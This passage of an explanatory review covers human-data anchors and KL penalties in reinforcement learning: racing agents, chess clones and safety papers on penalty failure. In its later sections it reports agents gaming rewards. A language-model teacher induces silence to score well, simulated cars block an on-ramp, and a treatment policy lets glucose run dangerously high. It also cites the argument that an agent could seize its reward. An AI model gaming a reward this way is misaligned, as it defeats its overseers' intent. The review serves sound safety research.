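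Their agent earns one reward for progress round the track and another that is largest on a reference line taken from human driving and falls as the car moves away from it. The researchers set a minimum average score for closeness to the line, and the training program adjusts the second reward's weight after each update, raising it when the score is below the target and lowering it when the score is above. For an ideal agent, a limit and a penalty of the right weight lead to the same policy, as in the invented game, so this method amounts to searching for the right weight during training.

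A single weight can enforce closeness only on average, so the car can run wide in one corner if it stays close enough to the line elsewhere. Similarly, an agent with a KL budget can overuse one rare action.

Many mistakes in racing have delayed effects. A car that enters a corner slightly too fast may not run wide until seconds later. The researchers therefore trained part of the network to predict the car's path over the next 100 steps, and added rewards for the predicted progress and closeness.

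The reference lines introduce the variation found between human laps. Ju and colleagues fitted a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve, to a compact description of the professionals' lines and drew new lines from it during training. The agent sees the next five seconds of its line and follows the same line for the whole lap, so the line serves the same purpose as InfoGAIL's code. But a Gaussian has only one peak, so if half the drivers entered a corner wide and half tight, many of the generated lines would run between the two, where none of them drove.

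Generating new lines made little difference on the laps used for training. On lines from laps the researchers had held back, it reduced the lap time from 66.87 to 66.64 seconds, but the agent didn't follow those lines any more closely.

### Results on three tracks

Ju and colleagues compared their constrained method with one that used AMP's adversarial reward, one that rewarded closeness to the reference line with a fixed weight, and one that rewarded progress alone. All four used the generated reference lines. The researchers trained each agent 20 times on Track A and five times on each of the other tracks, and averaged the fastest lap from each run. The table also gives the average sideways distance from the reference line during those laps.

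| | Track A | Track B | Track C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained | 66.23 s, 0.289 m | 66.89 s, 0.242 m | 69.69 s, 0.299 m |
| Adversarial | 66.78 s, 0.134 m | 67.40 s, 0.079 m | 69.82 s, 0.154 m |
| Closeness, fixed weight | 66.96 s, 0.455 m | 67.06 s, 0.274 m | 69.32 s, 0.730 m |
| Progress only | 67.21 s, 0.769 m | 67.46 s, 0.705 m | 69.91 s, 0.970 m |

On Track A, the constrained agent was about half a second faster than the adversarial one but drove more than twice as far from the line. Half a second is a lot in this sport, where, according to the paper, the top two qualifiers are typically less than 0.2 seconds apart. But the adversarial agent was better on every track for an engineer who mainly wants a driver that follows human lines.

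With the same target on all three tracks, the constrained agent's offset stayed between 0.24 and 0.30 metres. The fixed-weight agent's offset ranged from 0.27 to 0.73 metres. On Track C, the fixed-weight agent was the fastest of the four by more than a third of a second because it strayed so far from the line. The main practical advantage of the fixed target is that it kept closeness fairly steady when the track changed.

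The agents that earned reward only for progress were the slowest on every track. As with AlphaStar, human data seems to have helped agents discover how to do well.

### Could the adversarial method have been faster?

Ju and colleagues report that changing the weight on the adversarial agent's style reward did not effectively control its balance between speed and imitation. Their appendix suggests that this claim is too strong.

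| Weight of the adversarial reward | Lap time | Offset |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68.59 s | 0.141 m |
| 0.5 | 67.96 s | 0.134 m |
| 0.1 | 66.80 s | 0.124 m |
| 0.05 | 66.48 s | 0.164 m |
| 0.03 | 66.55 s | 0.193 m |
| 0.01 | 66.43 s | 0.431 m |

Raising the adversarial agent's weight above 0.1 made the car slower without bringing it closer to the line. Lowering it below 0.1 generally made the car faster and took it farther from the line. The main comparison used 0.1, which makes the adversarial method look slower than it needed to be. At 0.05, the adversarial agent was only a quarter of a second slower than the constrained agent in that comparison and still much closer to the line. The constrained method keeps an advantage at the fast end, since the adversarial agent with a weight of 0.01 was both slower and farther from the line.

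The comparison also changes more than one thing, because only the constrained agent predicted its own path. In a separate test with rewards for progress and closeness, adding the predictor without its look-ahead rewards cut the lap time from 66.53 to 66.32 seconds and the offset from 0.50 to 0.35 metres. Part of the constrained agent's lead may therefore come from prediction, and an adversarial agent might have benefited from it too.

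Setting the weight automatically made little difference to the results. With a well-chosen fixed weight of 1.6, the agent lapped in 66.23 seconds with an offset of 0.273 metres. With the automatic weight, it lapped in 66.16 seconds with an offset of 0.263 metres. Both differences are within the margin of error. But the researchers chose the fixed weight after seeing the automatic run. The benefit of the automatic weight is that it removes the need to search for a good weight on each new track.

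A fixed target would be harder to set for an adversarial agent because a discriminator's score, unlike a distance in metres, depends on how well the discriminator has learned to spot the agent so far. If the discriminator improved, the agent could fall below its target without any change in its driving.

### What closeness to a line leaves out

The offset measures the car's distance from a reference line but not when the car reaches each point, so an agent could follow a professional's line exactly while braking later than any person would. The offset also doesn't measure divergence between distributions. If every lap followed one average human line perfectly, the offset would be zero even though all the variation between drivers would be gone. Sampling different reference lines preserves variation in the car's path but not in its speed or pedal use.

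On one lap, the agent stayed within 0.34 metres of the human line on average, but it kept accelerating at two places where the driver had eased off the throttle before braking. Ju and colleagues describe this as correcting poor human actions caused by disturbances on the track. They may be right, and the change made the lap faster. But if drivers ease off because the car feels unstable, an engineer would want the simulated driver to do the same.

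The paper is also inconsistent about the closeness target. It gives 0.009 for the main results, 0.9 in one caption, and values from 0.85 to 0.97 when comparing different targets. The text equates 0.009 with an offset of about 0.325 metres. The most likely explanation is that the program multiplied the score by 0.01, since exp(−0.325²) is 0.90 and a hundredth of that is 0.009. With the formula and settings as printed, a target of 0.009 would allow the car to drive more than 20 metres from the line. The measured offsets show the real limit was much tighter, but anyone repeating the experiment would have to guess its value.

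### Tests against a professional's feedback

Ju and colleagues tested whether their agents responded to changes in the car as a person would. They used a simulator session in which a professional driver had tried several setups and described how each handled. They picked three of these setups, trained an agent for each, and had every agent drive 50 laps in all three.

Setup 2 produced the fastest laps but also the most variable. Setup 3 was slightly slower and more consistent, and the researchers judged it the best compromise. The driver likewise preferred stable, predictable cars to faster ones that were harder to control. The driver had complained that the car did not turn enough in Setup 1, and the agent trained on that setup used the controls more aggressively. In Setup 2, which the driver found better but more demanding, the agent braked earlier and more smoothly.

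This agreement is encouraging but rests on one driver's comments about three setups. The researchers did not report running the adversarial agent through the same test, so the agreement does not show that the constrained method was needed. They also did not report asking the driver to judge the agents' laps. They kept only the best 100 of the 150 laps in each setup, to exclude spins and other unusual events. This removes some of the inconsistency that the test was meant to measure, though it may be normal practice with human drivers.

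In a test with another car and track, engineers proposed four setups, each with the car's balance further toward the rear. They expected the first to turn too little and feared that the last would turn too sharply, but did not know which of the middle two would be better. The agents' laps suggested that the second setup was better. The paper does not report whether a professional agreed.

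## Choosing whose play to match in chess

The race-car agents copied professional drivers because engineers wanted a substitute for a professional. For many other agents, it isn't obvious whom to copy. Chess is a good place to compare the options because the website Lichess publishes its players' games and gives every player a rating based on wins and losses. A player rated 200 points above an opponent should win about 75% of the time. Researchers can train a clone on the games of players of one strength, or of a single person, and measure how accurately it predicts their moves.

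### A clone for each skill level

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020), in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, trained the nine Maia clones, some of which Jacob and colleagues later combined with search. Each learned from 12 million games between players in one 100-point rating band, with the bands ranging from around 1100 to around 1900. The researchers tested all nine on new games from every band. They left out the first five moves by each side, which people often know by heart, and moves made with less than 30 seconds on the clock.

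Each clone was best at predicting the moves of players at or near its own level, with an accuracy of 51% to 53%. The clone trained on 1900-rated players matched only 46% of the moves of 1100-rated players. Most clones did best one rating band above the players they had learned from, perhaps because a clone's first choice is the most popular move in its band, which leaves out many individual mistakes. Even the weakest and strongest clones picked the same move 65% of the time.

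Websites usually create weaker computer opponents by putting a hard cap on how many moves ahead a standard engine can search. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg tested 15 such versions of the engine Stockfish, which matched 33% to 41% of human moves. All of them predicted strong players better than weak ones. The versions that searched deepest were the best at predicting people of almost every level, including players they would easily beat. The cap weakened the engine without making its mistakes resemble those of weak players. Leela, an engine trained by self-play, matched at most 46% of human moves, the same as Maia's worst result. Stopping Leela's training early did not make it resemble weaker players either.

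### One clone with an adjustable rating

*Maia-2* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) replaced the separate clones with a single network that takes both players' ratings as inputs. As *Playing Dumb* (2026) explains, the rating changes how the network processes the features of a position, so it can predict different moves at different levels. The table gives the accuracy of Maia-2, and of a version trained on the same collection of games as Maia, on the original Maia test games.

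| Players' rating | Maia 1100 | Maia 1500 | Maia 1900 | Maia-2, same games | Maia-2, all games |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1600 | 51.5% | 50.8% | 48.5% | 51.5% | 51.7% |
| 1600 to 2000 | 49.1% | 52.6% | 52.3% | 53.5% | 54.2% |
| Over 2000 | 45.9% | 50.8% | 53.2% | 53.2% | 53.9% |
| Average | 48.8% | 51.4% | 51.3% | 52.7% | 53.3% |

Tang and colleagues report a gain of almost two percentage points for Maia-2, but they compare it with Maia 1500 at every level. A designer with several clones would use the one that suited each group. The best Maia results from each row average 52.4%, so Maia-2's advantage is about 0.8 points, or 0.3 when both learn from the same games.

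A larger benefit is consistency between levels. Separate clones can predict a good move at one rating, a blunder at the next and then a good move again, although people do not usually improve that way. Maia-2 gave the correct move a steadily higher probability as the rating rose in about 27% of positions, compared with 1% for the separate clones. Changing the player's own rating changed the predicted move up to 22% of the time, compared with at most 6% for the opponent's rating.

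Later models predict moves better. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) introduced Maia-3, which matched 57.1% of moves in a set of fast "blitz" games. On the same set, Maia-2 scored 52.0% and the closest-rated Maia clone scored 51.6%. Maia-2 was probably at a disadvantage because it had learned from slower games.

### Thinking time and resigning

*Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (Zhang, Jacob and colleagues, 2024) introduced Allie, which held the previous best result on those blitz games, matching 55.7% of moves. Allie also takes ratings as inputs, and it predicts how long a person would think and when they would resign. It learned its pace from records of human play, whereas AlphaStar's designers set a speed limit by rule.

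Allie's predicted thinking times had a correlation of 0.70 with the real ones, though it tended to predict shorter times than people took. It was trained to minimise squared error and predicts a single time for each position, not a distribution. If half the players moved after two seconds and half after 20, its best prediction would be 11 seconds, which none of them took. A model trained on human data can therefore remove the variation between players in the same position as completely as a fixed delay does.

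Allie resigned in 86.4% of the positions where a person had resigned, and in 0.1% of the others. Each test game supplied about 49 positions, so even at the 0.1% rate Allie might resign too early in as many as one game in 20. The share would be lower if several errors came from the same lost games.

### Models of single players

In *Learning Models of Individual Behavior in Chess*, McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues (2020) made personal clones of 400 players rated between 1000 and 2000 by training a copy of the Maia 1900 clone further on each player's games. The table compares these personal clones with the Maia clone nearest to each player's rating.

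| Games by the player | Nearest Maia | Personal clone |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 52.7% | 49.7% |
| 5,000 | 53.2% | 55.0% |
| 10,000 | 52.8% | 55.6% |
| 20,000 | 52.4% | 56.4% |
| 40,000 | 52.8% | 58.0% |

With enough data, matching one person instead of a skill band improved predictions by about four or five points. The personal clones also picked up differences that last from game to game. Given 100 games by an unknown member of the group, the researchers could identify the player 98% of the time by finding the clone that best predicted the moves. The figure fell to 55% when they left out each side's first 15 moves, so openings helped a great deal. Using only blunders raised it slightly, from 98% to 98.9%, so people of similar strength differ in the mistakes they make.

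Personal models of the very best players have gained much less accuracy. Sogliuzzo, Rautureau and Piette (2026) adapted Maia-2 to 16 past champions in *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors*, but this raised its average accuracy only from 45.0% to 45.5%.

Natural variation in a person's play lowers an agent's accuracy, so the researchers also measured the Jensen–Shannon divergence between each champion's moves and the model's, using a simplified map of board positions. The adapted model's divergence was 0.141 on a scale from zero to one. Adding search cut its accuracy to 26.3% but reduced the divergence to 0.101. Two samples of one champion's games differed by at most 0.069, and samples from different champions by at least 0.101. The model with search was therefore about as far from its target, on average, as the two most similar champions were from each other. Sogliuzzo and colleagues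 warn that search and the simplified map may smooth out differences, which would make the model look closer than it is.

### Two styles in one population

Suppose that in a certain kind of position, half the players always choose move A and half always choose move B, and that this choice comes up ten times in a game. A pooled anchor based only on the current position gives each move a probability of one half, which matches the population exactly at every move. But an agent that copies this anchor will switch between the two styles within a game, like the blended driver. It will make the same choice all ten times in only one game in 512, while the real players do so in every game.

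Penalizing divergence from this anchor discourages the agent from playing like any of the real players. An agent that always plays A has a reverse KL divergence from the anchor of ln 2, or 0.69 nats, at each of the ten decisions, while an agent that chooses at random has a divergence of zero.

Dividing the players by skill solves the problem only if players of similar skill share a style. If 80% of the weaker players always choose A, an anchor for that group plays A 80% of the time but makes the same choice throughout in only about 11% of games. A personal anchor keeps to one style but leaves out the players who use the other. To reproduce the whole population, a designer could pick one player's anchor at random for each game, as InfoGAIL samples one code for each episode.

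A pooled anchor could also keep to one style if it took earlier moves as input. Once those moves included the player choosing A, it would predict A for the rest of the game. Allie could in principle do this because it receives every move so far. Maia-3 receives the current position and the seven before it, which cover three of the player's own moves. Monroe and colleagues found that this history improved accuracy substantially but that a longer history didn't improve it significantly further. A player's lasting style may therefore be hard to detect within a single game, or may add little to predictions once recent moves are known.

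Real players vary more than those in the example. Tang and colleagues point out that the same person will not always make the same move in the same position. An anchor for one person should also keep that variation, rather than always playing the person's favourite move.

The accuracy figures above don't show whether an agent keeps to one style, because the researchers score each move in a position that people reached. *Amadeus* (2026) proposes a test closer to real play. Its models learn individual players' behaviour without seeing any games that players in a chosen group played against each other. The models then play each other, and the researchers compare the results with those real games.

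### When a narrow group has too little data

A narrower reference can produce a worse anchor. In the table above, personal clones trained on 1,000 games were three points less accurate than the nearest Maia clone, probably because they learned quirks of a small sample. A typical person would need about 1,000 hours to play 5,000 games, and fewer than 1% of Lichess players have played that many.

*Learning to Imitate with Less*, by Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2025), offers a way round this with the Maia4All method. It first adapts Maia-2 to the most active players in each of 11 rating bands, giving each player a separate code that Maia-2 takes as input. A second network then identifies which of these players a newcomer resembles. Maia4All averages their codes into a starting code for the newcomer, then adjusts it to fit the newcomer's games.

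With only 20 games from each newcomer, Maia4All predicted 53.2% of their moves, compared with 51.5% for Maia-2. Fitting a code directly to the newcomer's games, without first learning from the active players, reached 51.9%. The network seems to learn from the active players' records how people tend to differ, so a few games are enough to show roughly how a newcomer compares with them.

Adjusting only the newcomer's code and leaving the shared network alone worked better with 20 games, while adjusting both worked slightly better with about 500. A designer can therefore combine a personal anchor with a pooled one and let the personal part grow as more data comes in.

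This reply works less well for unusual players, because a model has fewer similar players to learn from. *Predicting Human Chess Moves* (2025), which sorts players into seven skill groups, reports the largest drops in accuracy for novices and experts. The small gains for the 16 champions fit this pattern, although Maia-2 also puts everyone rated over 2000 into one group, so it could learn little about world-class play specifically.

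### What filtering for experts removes

A designer might prefer to learn only from experts, just as Waymo's expert drivers supplied the anchors for self-taught cars. In chess, this would remove many of the mistakes that make ordinary play recognisable. The Maia clone of 1900-rated players predicted the moves of 1100-rated players nearly five percentage points less accurately than the 1100 clone did at its best. Maia also predicted serious human errors better than Leela did, so these errors are partly predictable and a clone can learn them.

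Selecting only the highest-rated games without checking the accounts would produce an anchor that mostly copied machines. *Matilda* (Carlson, 2026) found that computer accounts and accounts flagged for breaking Lichess's rules supplied 76% to 98% of the unfiltered data from players rated over 3000, but almost none at club level.

Clones also tend to play worse than the experts they copy. Zhang and colleagues measured the gap by testing Allie and Maia in 7,483 online games against 2,412 people. When set to match its opponent's rating, Allie without search was roughly even with players rated below 2100. Against players rated about 2500, it blundered in ways that such strong players do not, and it performed like someone rated 2136.

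Adding a search that ran longer where Allie predicted a person would think longer raised its performance rating to 2528, and the average gap between Allie's strength and its opponents' fell from 127 rating points to 49. Carlson also found that search helped predict strong players' moves. Using an engine to evaluate the 16 moves to which Maia-3 gave the highest probabilities raised accuracy from 60.1% to 66.1% for players rated over 3000 in blitz games, with computer and flagged accounts excluded. Information about individual style added only 0.2 percentage points more.

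The chess results therefore suggest that giving the anchor a rating as input is better than filtering the data. The designer can still get expert play, or an ordinary player's mistakes when the goal is a realistic opponent.

### The weight of prolific players

A pooled anchor usually counts every recorded move equally, so people who play more have more influence. Suppose 99 people have played 20 games each and one person has played 20,000. If that person always chooses A and everyone else always chooses B, the anchor will give A a probability of 91%, although 99% of the people never choose it. Limiting each person to 20 games would reduce that probability to 1%.

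Allie and Maia-3 both learned from data that balanced the number of games across ratings, but a few active players could still dominate a rating band. Maia4All limits each of its active players to about 2,500 games. Within that limit it still weights every position equally, and it deliberately learns from the most active players in each band. Tang and colleagues found that drawing those players evenly from all bands gave better predictions than drawing them only from low, middle or high ones, so the choice of players does affect the model.

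Carlson capped how much each player could contribute, but the results still depended on how he averaged them. For players rated 2900 to 3000, his model reduced a measure of prediction error by 11.9% when every move counted equally, but by 7.0% for a typical player, because predictions improved more for the more active players. Among the 105 players rated over 3000, predictions improved for 91%, so the gain there did not come from only a few active accounts.

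Capping or reweighting each person's contribution is therefore a practical answer, but none of these papers compares an anchor that counts people equally with one that counts moves equally. The right weighting also depends on whom the agent is meant to resemble. Equal weight for each person suits an agent meant to resemble a typical member of the site, but one meant to resemble a typical opponent should give prolific players more weight, because people who play online meet them more often.

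### The same choice for a cap

A designer who sets a hard cap from human data also has to choose which players to base it on. Suppose that, out of 100 players, 50 can reach at most 300 actions a minute, 45 can reach 400, and five can reach 600. A cap of 600 would rule out only speeds that none of them can reach, so an agent modelled on one of the slowest players could still act twice as fast as that player.

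A cap at the 95th percentile of players would be 400. It would prevent an agent from accurately imitating the five fastest people, but would let it exceed a slower player's limit by a third when imitating that player. A personal cap would hold each imitation to the speed of the person being imitated. A cap at a high percentile of skilled players may be enough for a fair contest, but simulating a particular person requires a personal cap.

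A percentile also depends on whether the designer counts people or recorded play. If the five fastest players each played ten times as many games as each of the others, and everyone always played at top speed, those five would supply about a third of the record, and the 95th percentile of recorded play would be 600 instead of 400. A maximum is even more sensitive to who is in the data, since one computer account could set it.

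Setting a personal cap takes a lot of data. If someone reaches their top speed in only one game in 50, a sample of 20 games has a two-in-three chance of missing it, and a cap based on a sample that missed it would forbid a speed the person really reaches. Maia4All can predict a newcomer's moves from 20 games by drawing on similar players, but similar players may have quite different physical limits.

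## What a penalty allows when the model of humans is wrong

A cap based on a small sample can forbid things people really do. An anchor policy tends to allow things people can't do, because it only predicts human behaviour and usually gives even impossible actions a little probability.

Behavioural cloning encourages this caution. When a person takes an action to which the clone gave probability p, the clone's error score rises by ln(1/p), so the score would become infinite if anyone took an action given zero probability. Reserving a probability of 0.001 for an action that never comes up adds only 0.001 nats per prediction, so training does little to correct the mistake. Under a reverse-KL penalty, however, this reserved probability reduces the penalty for always taking the action from infinity to 6.9 nats.

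In the invented game, playing an impossible 700 actions a minute in 5% of bursts barely changed the forward KL, which also measures how well a clone fits people. An agent that copied a clone with this flaw would incur no penalty. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) use a similar example in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* to show that an agent can be close to a good model of people without being close to people.

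### A rare habit within a modest budget

An agent can make a very rare habit permanent within a small KL budget if the anchor assigns a high probability to the habit continuing once it has begun. Suppose an agent has a budget of 10 nats for a conversation in which it writes 50 replies. Its anchor, a language model, assigns a probability of 1 in 1,000 to an empty reply. That probability rises to 1 in 5 after one empty reply, 1 in 2 after two, and 99% after three or more, because text that repeats a pattern usually continues it.

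The first empty reply adds 6.9 nats to the penalty, the second 1.6, the third 0.7, and the other 47 about 0.5 combined. The agent can therefore leave all 50 replies empty for a total penalty of 9.7 nats. If the anchor had kept giving each empty reply a one-in-a-thousand chance, the total would have been 345 nats.

Cohen and colleagues advise people who train language models to consider the total divergence instead of the average per token (a token is a word or piece of a word). An average can look harmless, like the silent agent's 0.19 nats per reply over the conversation. But with a total of 10 nats, an agent can always follow a course of behaviour to which the anchor assigns a probability of 1 in 22,000. With 20 nats, that probability can be as low as 1 in 485 million.

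### Why an ideal imitator would still hedge

Cohen and colleagues argue that better models and more data would not solve this, because even an ideal imitator would leave such openings in unfamiliar situations.

Their imitator is Bayesian. It considers every computer program that might describe how the demonstrators behave, gives shorter programs more weight at the start, and shifts weight toward those that predict the recorded actions well. Its prediction is the weighted average of the programs' predictions. When something happens for the first time, programs whose predictions have matched so far may predict different actions, and the records don't show which program is right. The imitator therefore has to spread its probability over these different actions, including simple behaviour that the demonstrators would never show.

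The theorem concerns an agent trying to maximise some reward and an event that has never happened before. For any target score below the maximum, there is a policy that achieves it from the moment the event occurs, while keeping its total divergence from the imitator over the rest of its life below a fixed limit. The limit depends on a small constant plus the number of bits needed to describe three things: the reward, the event, and the target score multiplied by the probability the imitator gave to the history so far.

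The proof pairs each program with a twin that behaves identically until the event and then pursues the reward. Both programs fit any record from before the event equally well, so the twin has less weight than the original only because it is longer. If the extra instructions take 20 bits, the reward-seeking twins together hold at least about a millionth of the imitator's total weight. An agent that behaves as they do therefore diverges from the imitator by at most 13.9 nats, however long it continues.

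This limit does not depend on the amount of human data. More data leaves fewer simple events that have never happened, but Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest one still to come grows extremely slowly. One example is a clock reaching a round number for the first time. An agent could imitate people until then, using none of its budget, and use it all afterwards. Cohen and colleagues compare this with self-driving cars, whose developers keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous data sets.

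The theorem assumes an imitator that considers every program, which no computer can run, and an agent that plans using the same ideal predictor's model of the world. It also shows only that a suitable policy exists, and training might never find it. The third description could be long, although a slight change to the target score may shorten it. Cohen and colleagues assume, but do not prove, that a near-maximal reward is dangerous. They base this on other work, including the argument that a capable agent could secure the highest reward by taking control of the reward itself.

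They do not conclude that KL is the wrong measure. Total variation distance, which measures how much probability has moved between actions, would be worse even with a perfect anchor. A 5% limit on it would let the agent in the invented game play at a speed of 700 in 5% of bursts, even though the anchor gave that speed zero probability.

### A teacher who says nothing

Cohen and colleagues looked for the same weakness in a real language model, Mixtral-8x7B, which was close to the state of the art at the time. The base model, trained only to predict text, played a student in a written conversation. The agent played the teacher, with the same base model as its anchor. A second program rated how positive each of the student's replies sounded, from zero to one, and the agent received that rating as its reward. Each conversation ended after 256 tokens.

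The researchers first tried the usual fixed penalty per token but could not find a weight that worked. With a low weight, the agent ignored the penalty once it found a rewarding strategy, and with a higher one it never learned anything. They therefore built a hard KL budget into the agent's network, set at 10 nats per conversation in some runs and 20 in others.

The agents learned to say nothing, because an empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned 0.5, and short exchanges left room for more of them. With a budget of 20 nats, the agent used much of it early to establish the silence, then changed from double to single line spacing to fit in more empty replies. A budget of 10 nats was too small for the change in spacing and did not guarantee silence, but the agent still used nearly all of it to move the conversation towards silence.

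When the researchers doubled the conversation length but kept the total budget the same, the average divergence per token halved. Empty replies became more frequent with a budget of 20 nats and stayed about as frequent as before with a budget of 10.

GPT-3.5 judged the base model's teaching better than the 20-nat agent's in 88.7% of comparisons and better than the 10-nat agent's in 84.7%. It judged the 10-nat agent's teaching better than the 20-nat agent's in 82.3%. These figures come from only three runs at each budget, because the researchers discarded a fourth 10-nat run in which the agent earned much less reward.

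Cohen and colleagues think it implausible that even one in 22,000 real teaching conversations would include a teacher who kept answering a student with silence. If they are right, the agent diverged from human behaviour by more than 10 nats while staying within 10 nats of the model of humans. Their guess is reasonable, but they did not count such conversations in the training data, and text from the web may include damaged transcripts with missing lines.

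They also state that the experiment does not directly validate their theory, because the base model and the training were too weak. In the theorem, the agent's behaviour is simple because maximising a reward takes few instructions to describe, whereas silence is simple for other reasons and happened to score well. The experiment does support the rest of the argument, that an agent can seek out simple, unhuman behaviour to which its anchor gives a small probability and then keep it up with little penalty.

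### An imitator that takes the lowest estimate

Cohen and colleagues' remedy is a pessimistic imitator, which keeps the most credible of its candidate models and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it. If these probabilities add up to less than one, the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks a person for help.

Suppose three equally credible models predict what a driver will do at a junction.

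| | Brake | Drive on | Reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Second model | 70% | 30% | 0% |
| Third model | 60% | 39% | 1% |
| Average | 60% | 39.7% | 0.3% |
| Pessimistic imitator | 50% | 30% | 0% |

An agent anchored to the average could reverse every time with a budget of 5.7 nats. If it were anchored to the pessimistic imitator instead, it could never reverse, whatever its budget, and the imitator would ask for help 20% of the time.

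If the true description of human behaviour is among the credible candidates, the pessimistic probability of an action never exceeds the probability that a human would take it. An agent within 10 nats of the imitator is therefore also within 10 nats of real people. Cohen and colleagues summarise the change as replacing "don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "don't do anything I mightn't do".

The exact version needs the same unlimited collection of programs as the Bayesian imitator, and nobody yet knows how to approximate it well. A designer could train several networks and take the lowest probability among them, but the networks might all share a mistake. Cohen and colleagues hesitate to recommend this where the outcome could be catastrophic, unless there is a strong argument that the networks cover all the important possibilities. The designer must also choose how many candidates to keep.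 Keeping too few might exclude the true one, while keeping many leads to more disagreement and more requests for help. In theory the requests become rare over time, but a person has to be available until they do.

Pessimism would also remove some real human variation. If one credible model omits a rare habit that people have, the agent can never show it. That may be acceptable in a safety system, but it would make the agent a poor simulation of ordinary drivers.

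One commenter in the LessWrong discussion *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* objected that the approach works only until someone wants an AI to do what they could not do themselves. Another replied that if a designer can extend a reward to new situations, extending a notion of normal behaviour may be no harder. The first answered that a designer can easily reward a cure for malaria without being able to recognise every step toward it as something a person might do. Another suggestion was to check whether the agent's behaviour looks normal at several scales, since a summary of a silent lesson would look odd even if each line break did not.

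Later work has applied pessimism to rewards instead of imitators. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) takes the lowest reward estimate from several models and keeps an ordinary KL penalty. In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), a KL penalty greatly helped language models trained on a standard reward model, but models trained on a pessimistic one did better without it. This suggests that a more cautious reward can partly replace the penalty, although the experiments did not test the pessimistic imitator.

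### Large errors in the reward

A penalty can also fail with a perfect anchor if the reward is wrong. *GARDO* (2025), a paper on image generators, points out that when the anchor gives two outputs the same probability, the reward alone determines which one the trained model favours. If the reward rates the worse output higher, the penalty does not correct the error.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies what happens when such errors can be very large. It deals mainly with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a language model learns from a reward model trained on people's judgements. It treats the reward as the sum of true value and error. The outcome depends on whether the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of an extreme value falls more slowly than any exponential.

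Suppose the chance of an error greater than t is 1/t³ under the anchor, so errors over 1,000 occur once in a billion times. An agent that raised this to once in a hundred would gain at least 10 points of average reward, with a KL divergence from the anchor of 0.15 nats. It could gain as much by making errors over a million occur once in 100,000 times, and the divergence would fall to 0.0003 nats. With a light tail, such as a chance of e⁻ᵗ, the divergence would be about 10 nats in both cases.

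Kwa and colleagues prove that, for any heavy-tailed reward, some policy earns arbitrarily high average reward with arbitrarily small KL divergence from the anchor. If the extra reward comes entirely from errors in the reward, the policy may be no more useful than the anchor. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

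If the error and the true value are independent and both light-tailed, and the true value has no upper limit, weakening the penalty makes the true value rise without limit. Independence is a hard condition to meet. Kwa and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which training too hard on a reward model made the results worse, and suggest that the errors in those experiments depended on the true value.

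They found little sign of heavy tails in their tests. Rewards from two open reward models mostly followed a roughly normal distribution, although one set of results for random text was ambiguous. They also searched for text that one model would overrate. Producing the best example 1% of the time would require 13.35 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by only two or three hundredths of a point. They could not search every possible text, and a light-tailed reward is evidence, but not proof, of light-tailed errors.

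A bounded reward rules out this failure. The win-or-lose rewards in board games and the points for reaching a destination in the driving studies are both bounded. But bounds suit some tasks badly. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a trading program that would stop distinguishing large losses from enormous ones. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proposes changing the penalty instead. It proves that limiting Rényi divergence, which can penalise large increases in probability more heavily than KL does, prevents unlimited gains for a broad class of heavy-tailed rewards.

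### Penalising where the agent ends up

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) also proposes a penalty that rises faster for rare behaviour. It uses the chi-squared divergence, which is the average of π/τ over the agent's behaviour, minus one. KL averages the logarithm of the same ratio, so it grows much more slowly.

In the invented game, the agent trained with λ = 1 had almost the same reverse KL as the agent that played 700 in 5% of bursts, although the anchor gave 700 a probability of only one in a million. The first agent's chi-squared divergence was 1.7, and the second's was 2,500. Chi-squared therefore protects much better against an anchor that wrongly gives a tiny probability to something impossible.

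Laidlaw and colleagues also apply the penalty to occupancy measures, which cover the situations an agent reaches as well as its actions. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, the reward put too much weight on the price of insulin. A policy could stay close to its anchor's actions by giving only slightly less insulin at each decision, while the patient's glucose moved far outside the healthy range.

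The reward in the traffic simulation was the average speed of all vehicles. Automated cars trained without a penalty blocked a motorway on-ramp, so traffic on the main road flowed freely while the cars on the ramp waited indefinitely. Human drivers hardly ever do this, so a penalty based on human driving should discourage it.

The theorem assumes that the stated reward has a correlation r with the true one under the anchor's behaviour. The true reward is certain to improve if the stated reward rises by more than √((1 − r²)χ²) standard deviations, where χ² is the chi-squared divergence between the occupancy measures. With a correlation of 0.8 and a divergence of 1, a gain of more than 0.6 standard deviations is enough. With the same correlation and a divergence of 2,500, the guarantee requires a gain of more than 30 standard deviations.

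The table shows the true reward in three of their five test settings, where higher (less negative) is better.

| | Traffic, thousands | Pandemic control | Glucose, thousands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor alone | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 |
| No penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 |
| KL on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 |
| KL on occupancy | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 |
| Chi-squared on occupancy | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 |
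| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 |

Every penalty prevented the worst results. In the glucose task, switching the penalty from actions to occupancy made a large difference, and switching from KL to chi-squared added little. In pandemic control, KL did slightly better than chi-squared when the penalty counted only the situations reached. The researchers report each method at the penalty weight that gave the best true reward. A designer who could not measure the true reward could not choose the weight this way.

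Occupancy measures are also harder to work with. Laidlaw and colleagues estimated the divergence with a discriminator, as in adversarial imitation, so errors in the discriminator can weaken the penalty. Their anchors were policies they could run in the simulator. They based the traffic anchor on a standard model of human driving, and the tests do not show what would happen if that model misrepresented real drivers.

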